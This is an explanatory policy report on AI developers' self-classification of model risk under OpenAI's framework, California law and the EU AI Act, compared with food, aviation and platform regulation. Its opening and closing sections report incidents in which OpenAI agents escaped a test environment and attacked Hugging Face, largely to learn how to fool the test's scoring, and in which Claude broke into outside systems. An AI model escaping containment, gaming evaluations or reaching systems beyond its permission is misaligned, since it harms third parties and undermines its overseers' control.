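In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing them on very hard hacking problems. About 700 agents, which are copies of a model that use tools and act without step-by-step instructions, joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that an unreleased research prototype led the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which has since been released, also took part.

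Several safety specialists argued that the attack met OpenAI's definition of Critical, which would have obliged the company to stop developing the models. Nolan asked OpenAI about this on 25 July (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, 2026). The company did not answer, but promised a technical report after a review.

It was unclear whether the models met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought they did on a plain reading, but pointed out that the flaws the models exploited might not cover "all severity levels". It is also unclear how to judge a single model by what hundreds of copies did together, some with far more computing time than OpenAI sells to customers.

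On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical, but it did not mention a rating for the prototype. On 1 September, OpenAI described a different model as the first it was designating Critical, which implies that the prototype never received that rating. OpenAI had deactivated the prototype by then, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026). Customers and independent researchers could never have tested it, so outsiders depend on OpenAI for any evidence about its rating.

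The attack also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that a model that had hacked another company on its own clearly had long-range autonomy, so even OpenAI's narrower reading now required the extra safeguards. The attack shows that the risk was real, because OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its researchers to what models in its own test environment were doing. But it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

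### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra, which the company says played no part in the attack. It announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. Astra also got from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating when the company released the model on 3 September.

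This is better evidence for self-designation than the rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, because it put a greater burden on OpenAI. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also delayed Astra's release by several weeks and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it watched. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to announce the rating, and the company did so before it was certain.

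OpenAI may have had mixed motives for rating Astra Critical. The attack had already drawn attention to its safety practices, so a low rating for a stronger model would have been hard to defend. A Critical rating can also help sales. Forlini reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue, and those customers can take the rating as a sign that Astra is unusually good at finding flaws.

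OpenAI also kept control of what the rating required. It had pledged to halt further development, but it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. That may be consistent with the pledge, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. Less than four weeks after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating, it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Around the same time, it split up the team that had assessed catastrophic risks and divided the work among senior staff in other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* pointed out that this left no single team with a complete view of the risks.

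OpenAI plans to revise the Preparedness Framework again. The revision could close the gaps that the disputes exposed, for example by defining long-range autonomy and explaining how to rate a group of agents. It could also narrow the definition of Critical. OpenAI would decide which changes to make.

### What California has done

The California Attorney General's office has not publicly said whether it agrees with the Midas Project's allegation. In February 2026 it told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. If the state found a violation of SB 53, the fines could reach millions of dollars.

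California acted on the Hugging Face attack at the end of September, when Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. The announcement, California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), also described continuing work to monitor whether AI companies comply with California law. OpenAI responded that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

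Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous, without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the legal basis as public nuisance and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, and mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. As far as is publicly known, the state has not yet asked a court to decide whether OpenAI read its own framework correctly.

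A public nuisance claim does not depend on how OpenAI classified a model, so Bonta can argue that the testing was dangerous without proving that the prototype was Critical or had passed a compute threshold. But the state brought this case four months after the attack, and Bonta's office says OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions about such incidents.

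## Self-classification in food, aviation and online platforms

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI classified one of its models correctly, and the main legal duties that depend on how a company classifies its models only began to apply in August 2025. Other industries have longer records of self-classification. American food manufacturers decide for themselves whether an ingredient needs government approval. Aircraft makers' employees approve much of the design of a new aircraft on the government's behalf. In the EU, online platforms count their own users, and the count determines whether they face the strictest rules.

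### Food ingredients

A 1958 law requires manufacturers to get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before adding a new substance to food. The law exempts any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. The exemption covered common ingredients such as oils, vinegar and flour. But the FDA lets manufacturers decide for themselves that a substance, even a novel one, is GRAS and sell it without informing the agency, as Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini explain in *Out of balance* (2023).

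On paper, the exemption keeps the same safety standard but lets the manufacturer, rather than the regulator, judge whether the evidence meets it. The manufacturer still needs evidence of the same quality as an approval would require, and the essential safety data must be public.

Since 1997 companies have been able to send the FDA a voluntary notice explaining why they consider an ingredient generally recognized as safe. The agency replies either that it has no questions or that the notice gives an insufficient basis for the claim. A company that runs into difficult questions can also ask the FDA to stop its review, and may then keep selling the ingredient. According to *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the FDA's economic analysis of a reform it proposed in 2026, the agency had finished with 1,215 notices by March 2025. It had no questions about 961, found 23 insufficient and stopped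 reviewing 231 at the company's request. About one in five of these voluntary notices therefore ended without the agency's agreement. The ingredients in those notices weren't necessarily unsafe, since a company may withdraw a notice to gather more data.

Nobody knows how many ingredients manufacturers have classified as GRAS without notifying the FDA. A 2011 study, based partly on interviews with people in the industry, put the number at about 1,000. The FDA now assumes between 1,000 and 3,000.

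The best-known study of who makes these decisions is *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013). It sorted the 451 notices that companies sent the FDA between 1997 and 2012 by who had judged the ingredient safe, and an outside contractor rechecked a random 15%. The decision was made by an employee of the manufacturer in 22.4% of cases, by an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13.3%, and by a panel of experts chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant in 64.3%. No company had used a standing panel chosen by a third party, which the researchers considered the most independent option short of the FDA itself.

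The same experts also served repeatedly. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and 225 panels included at least one of the ten busiest experts. A defender of the system, quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, replied that the researchers should be pleased that a toxicologist of such standing had taken part so often. Neltner and colleagues accepted that experienced panellists may know the criteria better, and stressed that they had not checked whether any decision was wrong. Their figures show that almost everyone who made these decisions had a financial reason to say yes, but not how often it affected the answer. The figures cover only the ingredients that companies chose to tell the FDA about.

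The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already criticised the arrangement. GAO's *Food Safety* (2010) concluded that the FDA could not ensure the safety of all new GRAS ingredients because it generally had no information about those that companies did not report to it. The FDA also didn't check whether companies had assessed ingredients properly, and had not systematically revisited older GRAS ingredients since the 1980s. Two of GAO's six recommendations remain open, including the most basic, that companies should have to tell the FDA what they have decided.

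Some of the closed recommendations achieved little. GAO had asked for steps to limit conflicts of interest, and it accepted the FDA's non-binding guidance on choosing expert panels as meeting the request. Matouskova and colleagues examined panels that companies convened in the three years after the draft guidance came out and found that none had followed it. From 2015 to 2020, seven people held 46% of all panel seats.

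#### What happens when the FDA does not know

Neltner and colleagues found only one case between 1997 and 2012 in which the FDA sought out a safety decision that it had not been sent. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers, the agency asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had determined that the caffeine was GRAS. None of them had done the assessment, and nobody had noticed because the law did not require them to file anything. All four seem to have removed the caffeine after the FDA sent warning letters.

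The second case is tara flour, which Daily Harvest used in a lentil dish in 2022. About 400 people reported falling ill. The FDA had never received a notice for the ingredient, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026), and it later concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to consider it GRAS. However, the agency has found no evidence that tara flour caused the illnesses, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *FDA Issues Update on Post-Market Assessment of Tara Flour*. The case is therefore better evidence of a wrong classification than of harm caused by one.

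#### The reform

In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending the practice of companies deciding that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) without notifying the agency. The FDA published a proposed rule on 11 August 2026. Companies would have to notify the agency of most GRAS ingredients, including those already on sale, but they could still make the decision themselves and start selling before the agency finished its review. For a year after the rule took effect, makers of existing ingredients could file a short form without the safety data.

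The rule is still a proposal, open for public comment until 9 December 2026. Once it is final, companies would have roughly 20 months to comply. Even then, a company that failed to notify the FDA could keep selling its ingredient, though the FDA might review the ingredient sooner (Mondaq, *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, 2026). The consumer group CSPI (2026) called the rule an important step but complained that it lacks clear means of enforcement. Lawyers expect a dispute over whether the FDA has the authority to require notices at all. New York's legislature passed its own disclosure bill, but the governor vetoed it on 20 November, partly because the federal rule was pending.

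For years the FDA resisted compulsory notices because it thought they would take too much of its staff's time, according to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026). The FDA now estimates that the rule requiring notices would cost a total of about $10.5 million a year across thousands of companies and the agency itself.

#### An industry panel for flavours

Flavourings are classified through a separate route, similar to what the Frontier Model Forum might do if it classified models. The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, a trade body, runs a standing expert panel that decides whether flavourings are GRAS. Food companies generally accept its decisions. The FDA counts 3,016 substances that the panel has evaluated, of which 1,740 are not covered by an FDA regulation and depend on the GRAS exemption. The panel reports its decisions to the FDA and periodically publishes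 them, but not its reasons or the safety data. An industry body can evidently classify products on a large scale and win the trust of its own industry, but outsiders have little evidence for judging whether its classifications are correct.

A food company usually has more to gain from classifying an ingredient as "generally recognised as safe" (GRAS) than an AI developer has from denying that its model is a frontier model. A GRAS ingredient avoids the whole approval process, whereas most frontier AI laws require reports and safety plans, not permission to sell. The FDA also has to keep track of an estimated 1,700 ingredient makers, while only a handful of companies build frontier models.

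### Aircraft certification

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the design meets its safety rules. The agency does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises a unit inside the manufacturer to do much of the work. The company pays the unit's members, but they represent the FAA when they examine drawings and test results and decide whether the design complies. The FAA chooses which decisions to hand over and can take them back.

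The FAA had a good safety record under this system. But by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than 50. Early in the programme, the FAA let Boeing handle 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016 the number had risen to 79, according to a 2020 chronology by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

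#### What Boeing did not tell the regulator

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one at a time, contrary to an FAA requirement, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). Sensor failures set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

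At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training, according to minutes described in the House committee's final report. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. An employee who represented the FAA inside Boeing agreed.

Boeing also withheld the result of a flight simulator test in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to recognise and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, an outcome the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines are based on pilots reacting within four seconds. The committee conceded that Boeing had no duty to share the result, but called its silence "inconceivable and inexcusable", according to Business Jet Traveler. The committee also documented several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to pass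 on information relevant to safety.

In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and made it much stronger. Federal prosecutors said that two Boeing pilots had concealed this from the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need. As a result, airline pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Boeing admitted the facts in January 2021 and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and victims' families. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

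The House report, written by Democratic staff, blamed deception by Boeing as well as engineering failures and poor government oversight, as Levin reported in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020). The inspector general's 2021 audit put more weight on the certification process. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it left the FAA with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS, according to CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021). The two accounts are compatible, and the audit's finding is more troubling for anyone designing a system of checks, because an inspector who checked only whether everyone had followed the procedure would have found little wrong.

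After the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

#### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but made it harder to withhold information. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, and how that system might fail. The FAA must approve each member of a manufacturer's unit and assign its own advisers to them. It must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical design features. Managers who improperly pressure unit members face fines, and employees who report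 safety problems have more legal protection.

Two months after the law passed, the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's unit and was short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). However, the FAA has used its power to take work back from Boeing. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it returned only part of that job in September 2025.

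Aviation is an imperfect comparison because Boeing's staff mostly decided whether an aircraft met the rules, rather than whether the rules applied to it. The FAA also works from detailed engineering standards refined over decades, and AI regulators have nothing similar. The closest parallel is the choice to call MCAS an extension of an old system, since a developer could likewise describe a new model as an update to one it has already assessed.

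### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the risks they pose to society, pay for a yearly independent audit and give researchers access to data. Since February 2023, all but the smallest platforms have had to publish their user numbers every six months.

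The company counts its users, but the European Commission decides whether its service is very large. The Commission can ask the company how it reached its figure and use any other information it has. It can designate a service even if the company publishes no number. The company has four months to comply after designation.

The Commission made its first 19 designations in April 2023, two months after the first figures came out. They covered 17 platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, Wikipedia, Amazon's store and the fashion retailer Zalando, and two search engines, Google Search and Bing. The Commission added three pornography sites that December, including Pornhub, which had reported only 33 million users. The Commission investigated and concluded that Pornhub had more than 45 million. The shopping sites Shein and Temu followed in 2024, as did another pornography site, XNXX. In January 2026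 the Commission designated WhatsApp because of its public channels, which had about 52 million users. It has also removed Stripchat, one of the three sites added in December 2023, after its user numbers stayed below the threshold for a year.

#### The Zalando and Amazon judgments

Zalando sells its own stock and also lets outside sellers use its website. It argued that only the outside sellers' part was legally an online platform. The website had more than 83 million monthly users, far above the threshold. Zalando estimated from the outside sellers' share of its sales that only about 30 million of them counted, which put it well below the threshold.

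The EU's General Court ruled against Zalando on 3 September 2025, holding that anyone who had seen an outside seller's listings counted as a user of the platform, even if they had bought nothing. Because Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million visitors had seen those listings, the court found that the Commission was entitled to assume all of them had. The missing information therefore counted against the company. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-5.3-Codex, treating missing evidence about long-range autonomy as a reason to apply fewer safeguards.

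Amazon did not dispute its user numbers but argued that the threshold itself was unlawful, because online shops do not pose the kind of risk to society that the strictest duties address. The General Court rejected this argument on 19 November 2025, holding that lawmakers had wide discretion and could reasonably conclude that very large marketplaces pose such risks, for example by spreading illegal products to many people. By this reasoning, a numerical threshold can be lawful even if it is only a rough guide to risk, which would help the EU defend its compute threshold for AI models. Amazon and Zalando both said they would appeal.

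The Commission has been less successful in settling how to count users. In September 2025 the same court annulled the supervision fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the fees depended on user numbers and the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong type of legal act.

### The three arrangements compared

| | Food ingredients (US) | Aircraft (US) | Online platforms (EU) |
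|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company disclose its decision? | No, although the FDA has proposed requiring it | Yes, to the FAA, with a stronger duty since 2020 | Yes, it must publish its user numbers every six months |
| Can an outsider recompute it? | Partly, if the outsider knows about the ingredient, because the essential safety data must be public | The FAA can, if it has the company's test data; the public cannot | Roughly, from estimates of web traffic; an exact count needs the company's records |
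| Can the regulator override it? | Yes, but usually after the ingredient is on sale | Yes, before or after the aircraft enters service | Yes, using any information it has |
| What happens if it is wrong? | The ingredient becomes an unapproved additive, which the FDA can seize or ban | The FAA can ground the aircraft, and the company may face fines or prosecution | The Commission designates the service anyway, and can fine a company up to 1% of turnover for misleading answers |

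All three regulators could override the company, so that power does not explain why the results differed. The FDA could act against an ingredient only if it knew someone was selling it. The FAA knew about MCAS but not how strong it had become or how slowly a pilot had reacted to it. The Commission had a published number for every large platform and could see which numbers looked too low.

The penalties, though they look severe, mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Seizing an ingredient or grounding an aircraft prevents further harm but does nothing for people already harmed. A late designation under the Digital Services Act does less harm, because it only delays the platform's risk assessments by some months.

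The Boeing case also shows that a company can disclose its conclusion but leave out the evidence against it. If an AI company told a regulator only that a model was below a capability threshold, that would be like Boeing telling the FAA only that pilots could handle an MCAS failure. The regulator would also need the test results, especially any that suggest the model is above the threshold.

### How AI models differ

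The Digital Services Act works mainly because users can be counted. Zalando and the Commission disagreed about which visitors to include, but once the court had settled that question, Zalando's 83 million users were clearly above the threshold of 45 million. AI capability can't be counted in this way, because a model's score on a hacking test depends on which tools it has, how long it may work and how skilfully the testers set it up. A model that fails a test may still succeed with a better-equipped tester. A court could order a developer to include certain tests, but the results would not be an exact measure of what the model can do.

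A capability threshold is closer to the food standard in that both depend on experts' judgement of incomplete evidence. The food standard is met when qualified experts generally agree that a substance is safe. Toxicologists have long-established methods for testing this, while researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities are still developing theirs.

Training compute is a much better match for user numbers, because it is also a single figure. A legislature could copy the European arrangement almost exactly by requiring developers to publish the figure for each large model, letting a regulator demand the calculation behind it, and allowing the regulator to designate a model on other evidence. The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers to notify the Commission when a model meets the compute threshold. But compute is harder to check than user numbers. Outsiders can estimate a website's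 traffic every month from a sample of internet users, whereas a training run happens once, inside a data centre, and nobody can measure it again if the developer has not kept good records.

AI models also change too fast for the timetable that works for platforms. The Digital Services Act averages user numbers over six months and then gives platforms four more months to comply. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for software developers that July, before a six-month average would have been complete. The Commission can also see a platform approaching the user threshold, because platforms gain users gradually and in public, whereas an AI developer can cross a compute threshold in a single unannounced training run.

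## The EU's duty to notify the Commission

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent unannounced training runs by requiring developers to report them. A company whose model meets the Act's test for the most advanced models must tell the European Commission within two weeks, a period that can begin before training ends. If the company doesn't, the Commission can classify the model itself. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, does most of this work. The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

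### Which models the duty covers

The Act's top category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model enters the category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the Act as of 27 July 2026.

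In Springlex's copy, Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes that open the Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Taken literally, this definition is stricter than the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month test. Article 51 calls for suitable methods of evaluation, "including indicators and benchmarks", but does not specify a benchmark or score.

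In practice, the Act relies mostly on a compute threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must change this threshold when technical progress requires it, and can do so without a new vote on the whole Act. The July 2026 text still has the original figure.

The presumption now covers models that are far from the most advanced. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, is above the threshold, so a company that trained an equally large model today would have to notify the Commission even if the model were no more capable than GPT-4.

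A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still have high-impact capabilities, perhaps because its developer distilled it from a larger one. The developer must then notify the Commission, but this case is harder because the duty depends on what the model can do, and no numerical threshold settles that. A dishonest developer could explain its failure to notify by saying that its model falls just short of the best, which an honest developer might also conclude.

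### Notifying the Commission and arguing against classification

The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when the company learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the early deadline on the grounds that companies plan large training runs in advance.

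A company can argue in its notification that its model, as an exception, does not pose systemic risks even though it meets the condition. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these arguments must concern the model's capabilities. The company has to prove its case, and if it fails, the Commission must reject the arguments and the model stays in the category. Missing evidence therefore counts against the company, as it did against Zalando. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the company's duties while the company waits.

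A company that believes its model is outside the category sends the Commission nothing. The Act does not ask for a below-threshold statement, which is a signed statement, with supporting figures, that a model does not meet the definition. The Commission therefore cannot tell from the lack of a notification whether a developer has correctly worked out that its model is too small or is hiding a large one.

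### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. DATUREX's *Recital 113* states that this power covers models whose developers failed to notify the Commission and models that nobody had known to meet the requirements.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* lists what the Commission must take into account:

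- the number of parameters in the model
- the quality or size of its training data
- its training compute, or a combination of other signs such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text and images
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
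- the number of registered end-users

The compute criterion is useful even when a developer doesn't disclose its figure, because the Commission can rely on estimates of cost or electricity use instead. The last two criteria don't depend on how the company trained the model, so a very widely used model could qualify even if it were less capable than the leading models. The Commission adds in its answers to common questions that autonomy and the use of tools can be decisive.

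A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give detailed and objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A public list would help outsiders, such as companies that build products on a model, notice that it is missing and ask why.

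### An invented model, with and without a notification

Suppose a company called Alder plans to sell a general-purpose model, Heron, in the EU. On 1 March it reserves enough computing power for a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training starts on 1 April and lasts 90 days at a steady rate, so Heron passes 10^25 FLOP around 1 May. Alder releases it on 1 October.

| Date | What the Commission knows if Alder notifies it | What the Commission knows if Alder stays silent |
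|---|---|---|
| 15 March (deadline for notification) | The planned compute, from Alder | Nothing |
| 1 May (Heron passes 10^25 FLOP) | That a model above the threshold is in training, from Alder | Nothing, unless an employee reports it |
| 1 October (release) | Alder's figures, its risk assessment and any arguments against classification | That Heron exists, from the public launch, and what outside testers find |
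| 1 December (AI Office requests documents) | Any further details it asked for, from Alder | Heron's training compute, from Alder, which risks a fine if it lies |
| 1 February (the Commission designates Heron) | No designation needed | Alder's answers and outside evidence, weighed under Annex XIII |

If Alder notifies the Commission, it might argue that Heron performs no better than models released two years earlier. The Commission could test that claim by looking at the benchmark results and, once Heron is public, rerunning the tests. Heron would stay in the category unless the Commission accepted the argument.

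If Alder says nothing, more than six months pass between the missed deadline and the first public sign of the model. The Commission could still hear from other people. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI companies and a separate channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. But no businesses are building on Alder's model before its release, and Alder's own staff may be the only people who know how large the run is.

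After release, the Commission can start with the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, which includes training compute. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk, which may be what the Commission is trying to establish. It could still ask them for other information. After the Commission designated Heron on 1 February, Alder could not ask for a reassessment until August.

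In both versions the exact compute figure comes from Alder. An honest notification gives the Commission that figure much earlier, but doesn't confirm it.

### No official count of notified models

The Commission does not appear to have published the list. Its page on Article 52 does not link to one. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* confirms that companies have been supplying information since 2025 but does not give the number of notified models. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions the AI Office's first enforcement actions but no designation. No official page shows how many models companies have notified or whether the Commission has designated any.

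Unofficial counts of systemic-risk models contradict each other. Compliance Kit's *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)* put the total at about 25 worldwide in April 2026, while Tech Jacks Solutions gave 12, based on Epoch AI's data from the same month. Neither figure is a count of notifications to the Commission. Compliance Kit's count deserves little weight because it also states that GPT-4 used around 10^26 FLOP, five times Epoch AI's estimate.

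Even a complete list might leave out some well-known models, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, because the rules will not apply until August 2027 to models that were on the market before August 2025.

### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers, evaluate models and require access to do so, and order companies to correct problems (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). If necessary, it can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). If Alder had a turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million for deliberately or negligently failing to notify the Commission.

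The Commission prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use these powers when talks are not enough. The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

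Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the Commission had sent the safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A Mondaq article gives the second figure as more than 30. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission evidently makes its own judgment about which developers matter most, and it can question them without waiting for them to submit a notification.

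If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office's next step is to evaluate the model itself. The office does not appear to have evaluated or restricted a model, or fined a developer, under these rules yet.

### Whether the Act covers research and testing before release

The attack on Hugging Face raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer has not released, and the answer also affects classification. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer places a model on the market by making it available in the EU for the first time. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before release (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu,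 *Article 51*).

Huxiu argues in its legal analysis *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that these definitions together create a gap. If the duties to evaluate models, secure them and report serious incidents begin only when a company places a model on the market, they may not apply to a dangerous model still in testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers made a similar objection after the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

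However, the notification rule suggests that the Act was meant to reach some unreleased models. A company must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will meet the condition, which can be months before release. That early deadline would have little purpose if every unreleased model were outside the Act. Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce possible risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run.

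These arguments are strongest for a model that the company intends to sell in the EU. The research exception would then protect early experiments without letting the company put off all its duties until launch. The arguments are weaker for a model that the company never intends to release. The Hugging Face attack involved both kinds, so the Commission could have a good case about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released, and a poor one about the unreleased prototype that led the attack.

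The Act may still apply to a company that uses a model internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. The Act might therefore cover an advanced model that a company used only to write its own code.

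But putting a system into service means supplying it for use in the EU. A model that ran only in American data centres, for American staff, might never be put into service in this sense. If so, its developer would have no duty to tell the Commission about it, even after training it with 100 times the threshold amount of compute and using it for years. Employees would be best placed to report the model, but even if they did, the Commission might lack the power to designate it.

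The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since universities and companies could hardly do research if every experiment carried the same duties as a finished product. It is much harder to justify for a model that can do serious harm outside the developer's premises during a test. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems aimed at planned trials outside a laboratory, and it is uncertain whether an accidental escape would qualify.

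### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is planning to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, although the decision could slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. As of 6 December it had not opened any. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

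The cases concern OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and tests in which Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three organisations. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That approach would rely on the duty to assess risks from development, and the companies could argue that the research exclusion applies.

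Constantin reported that the AI Office had already found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. It then asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. Bloomberg dates these questions to October, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the AI Office sent them on 6 November.

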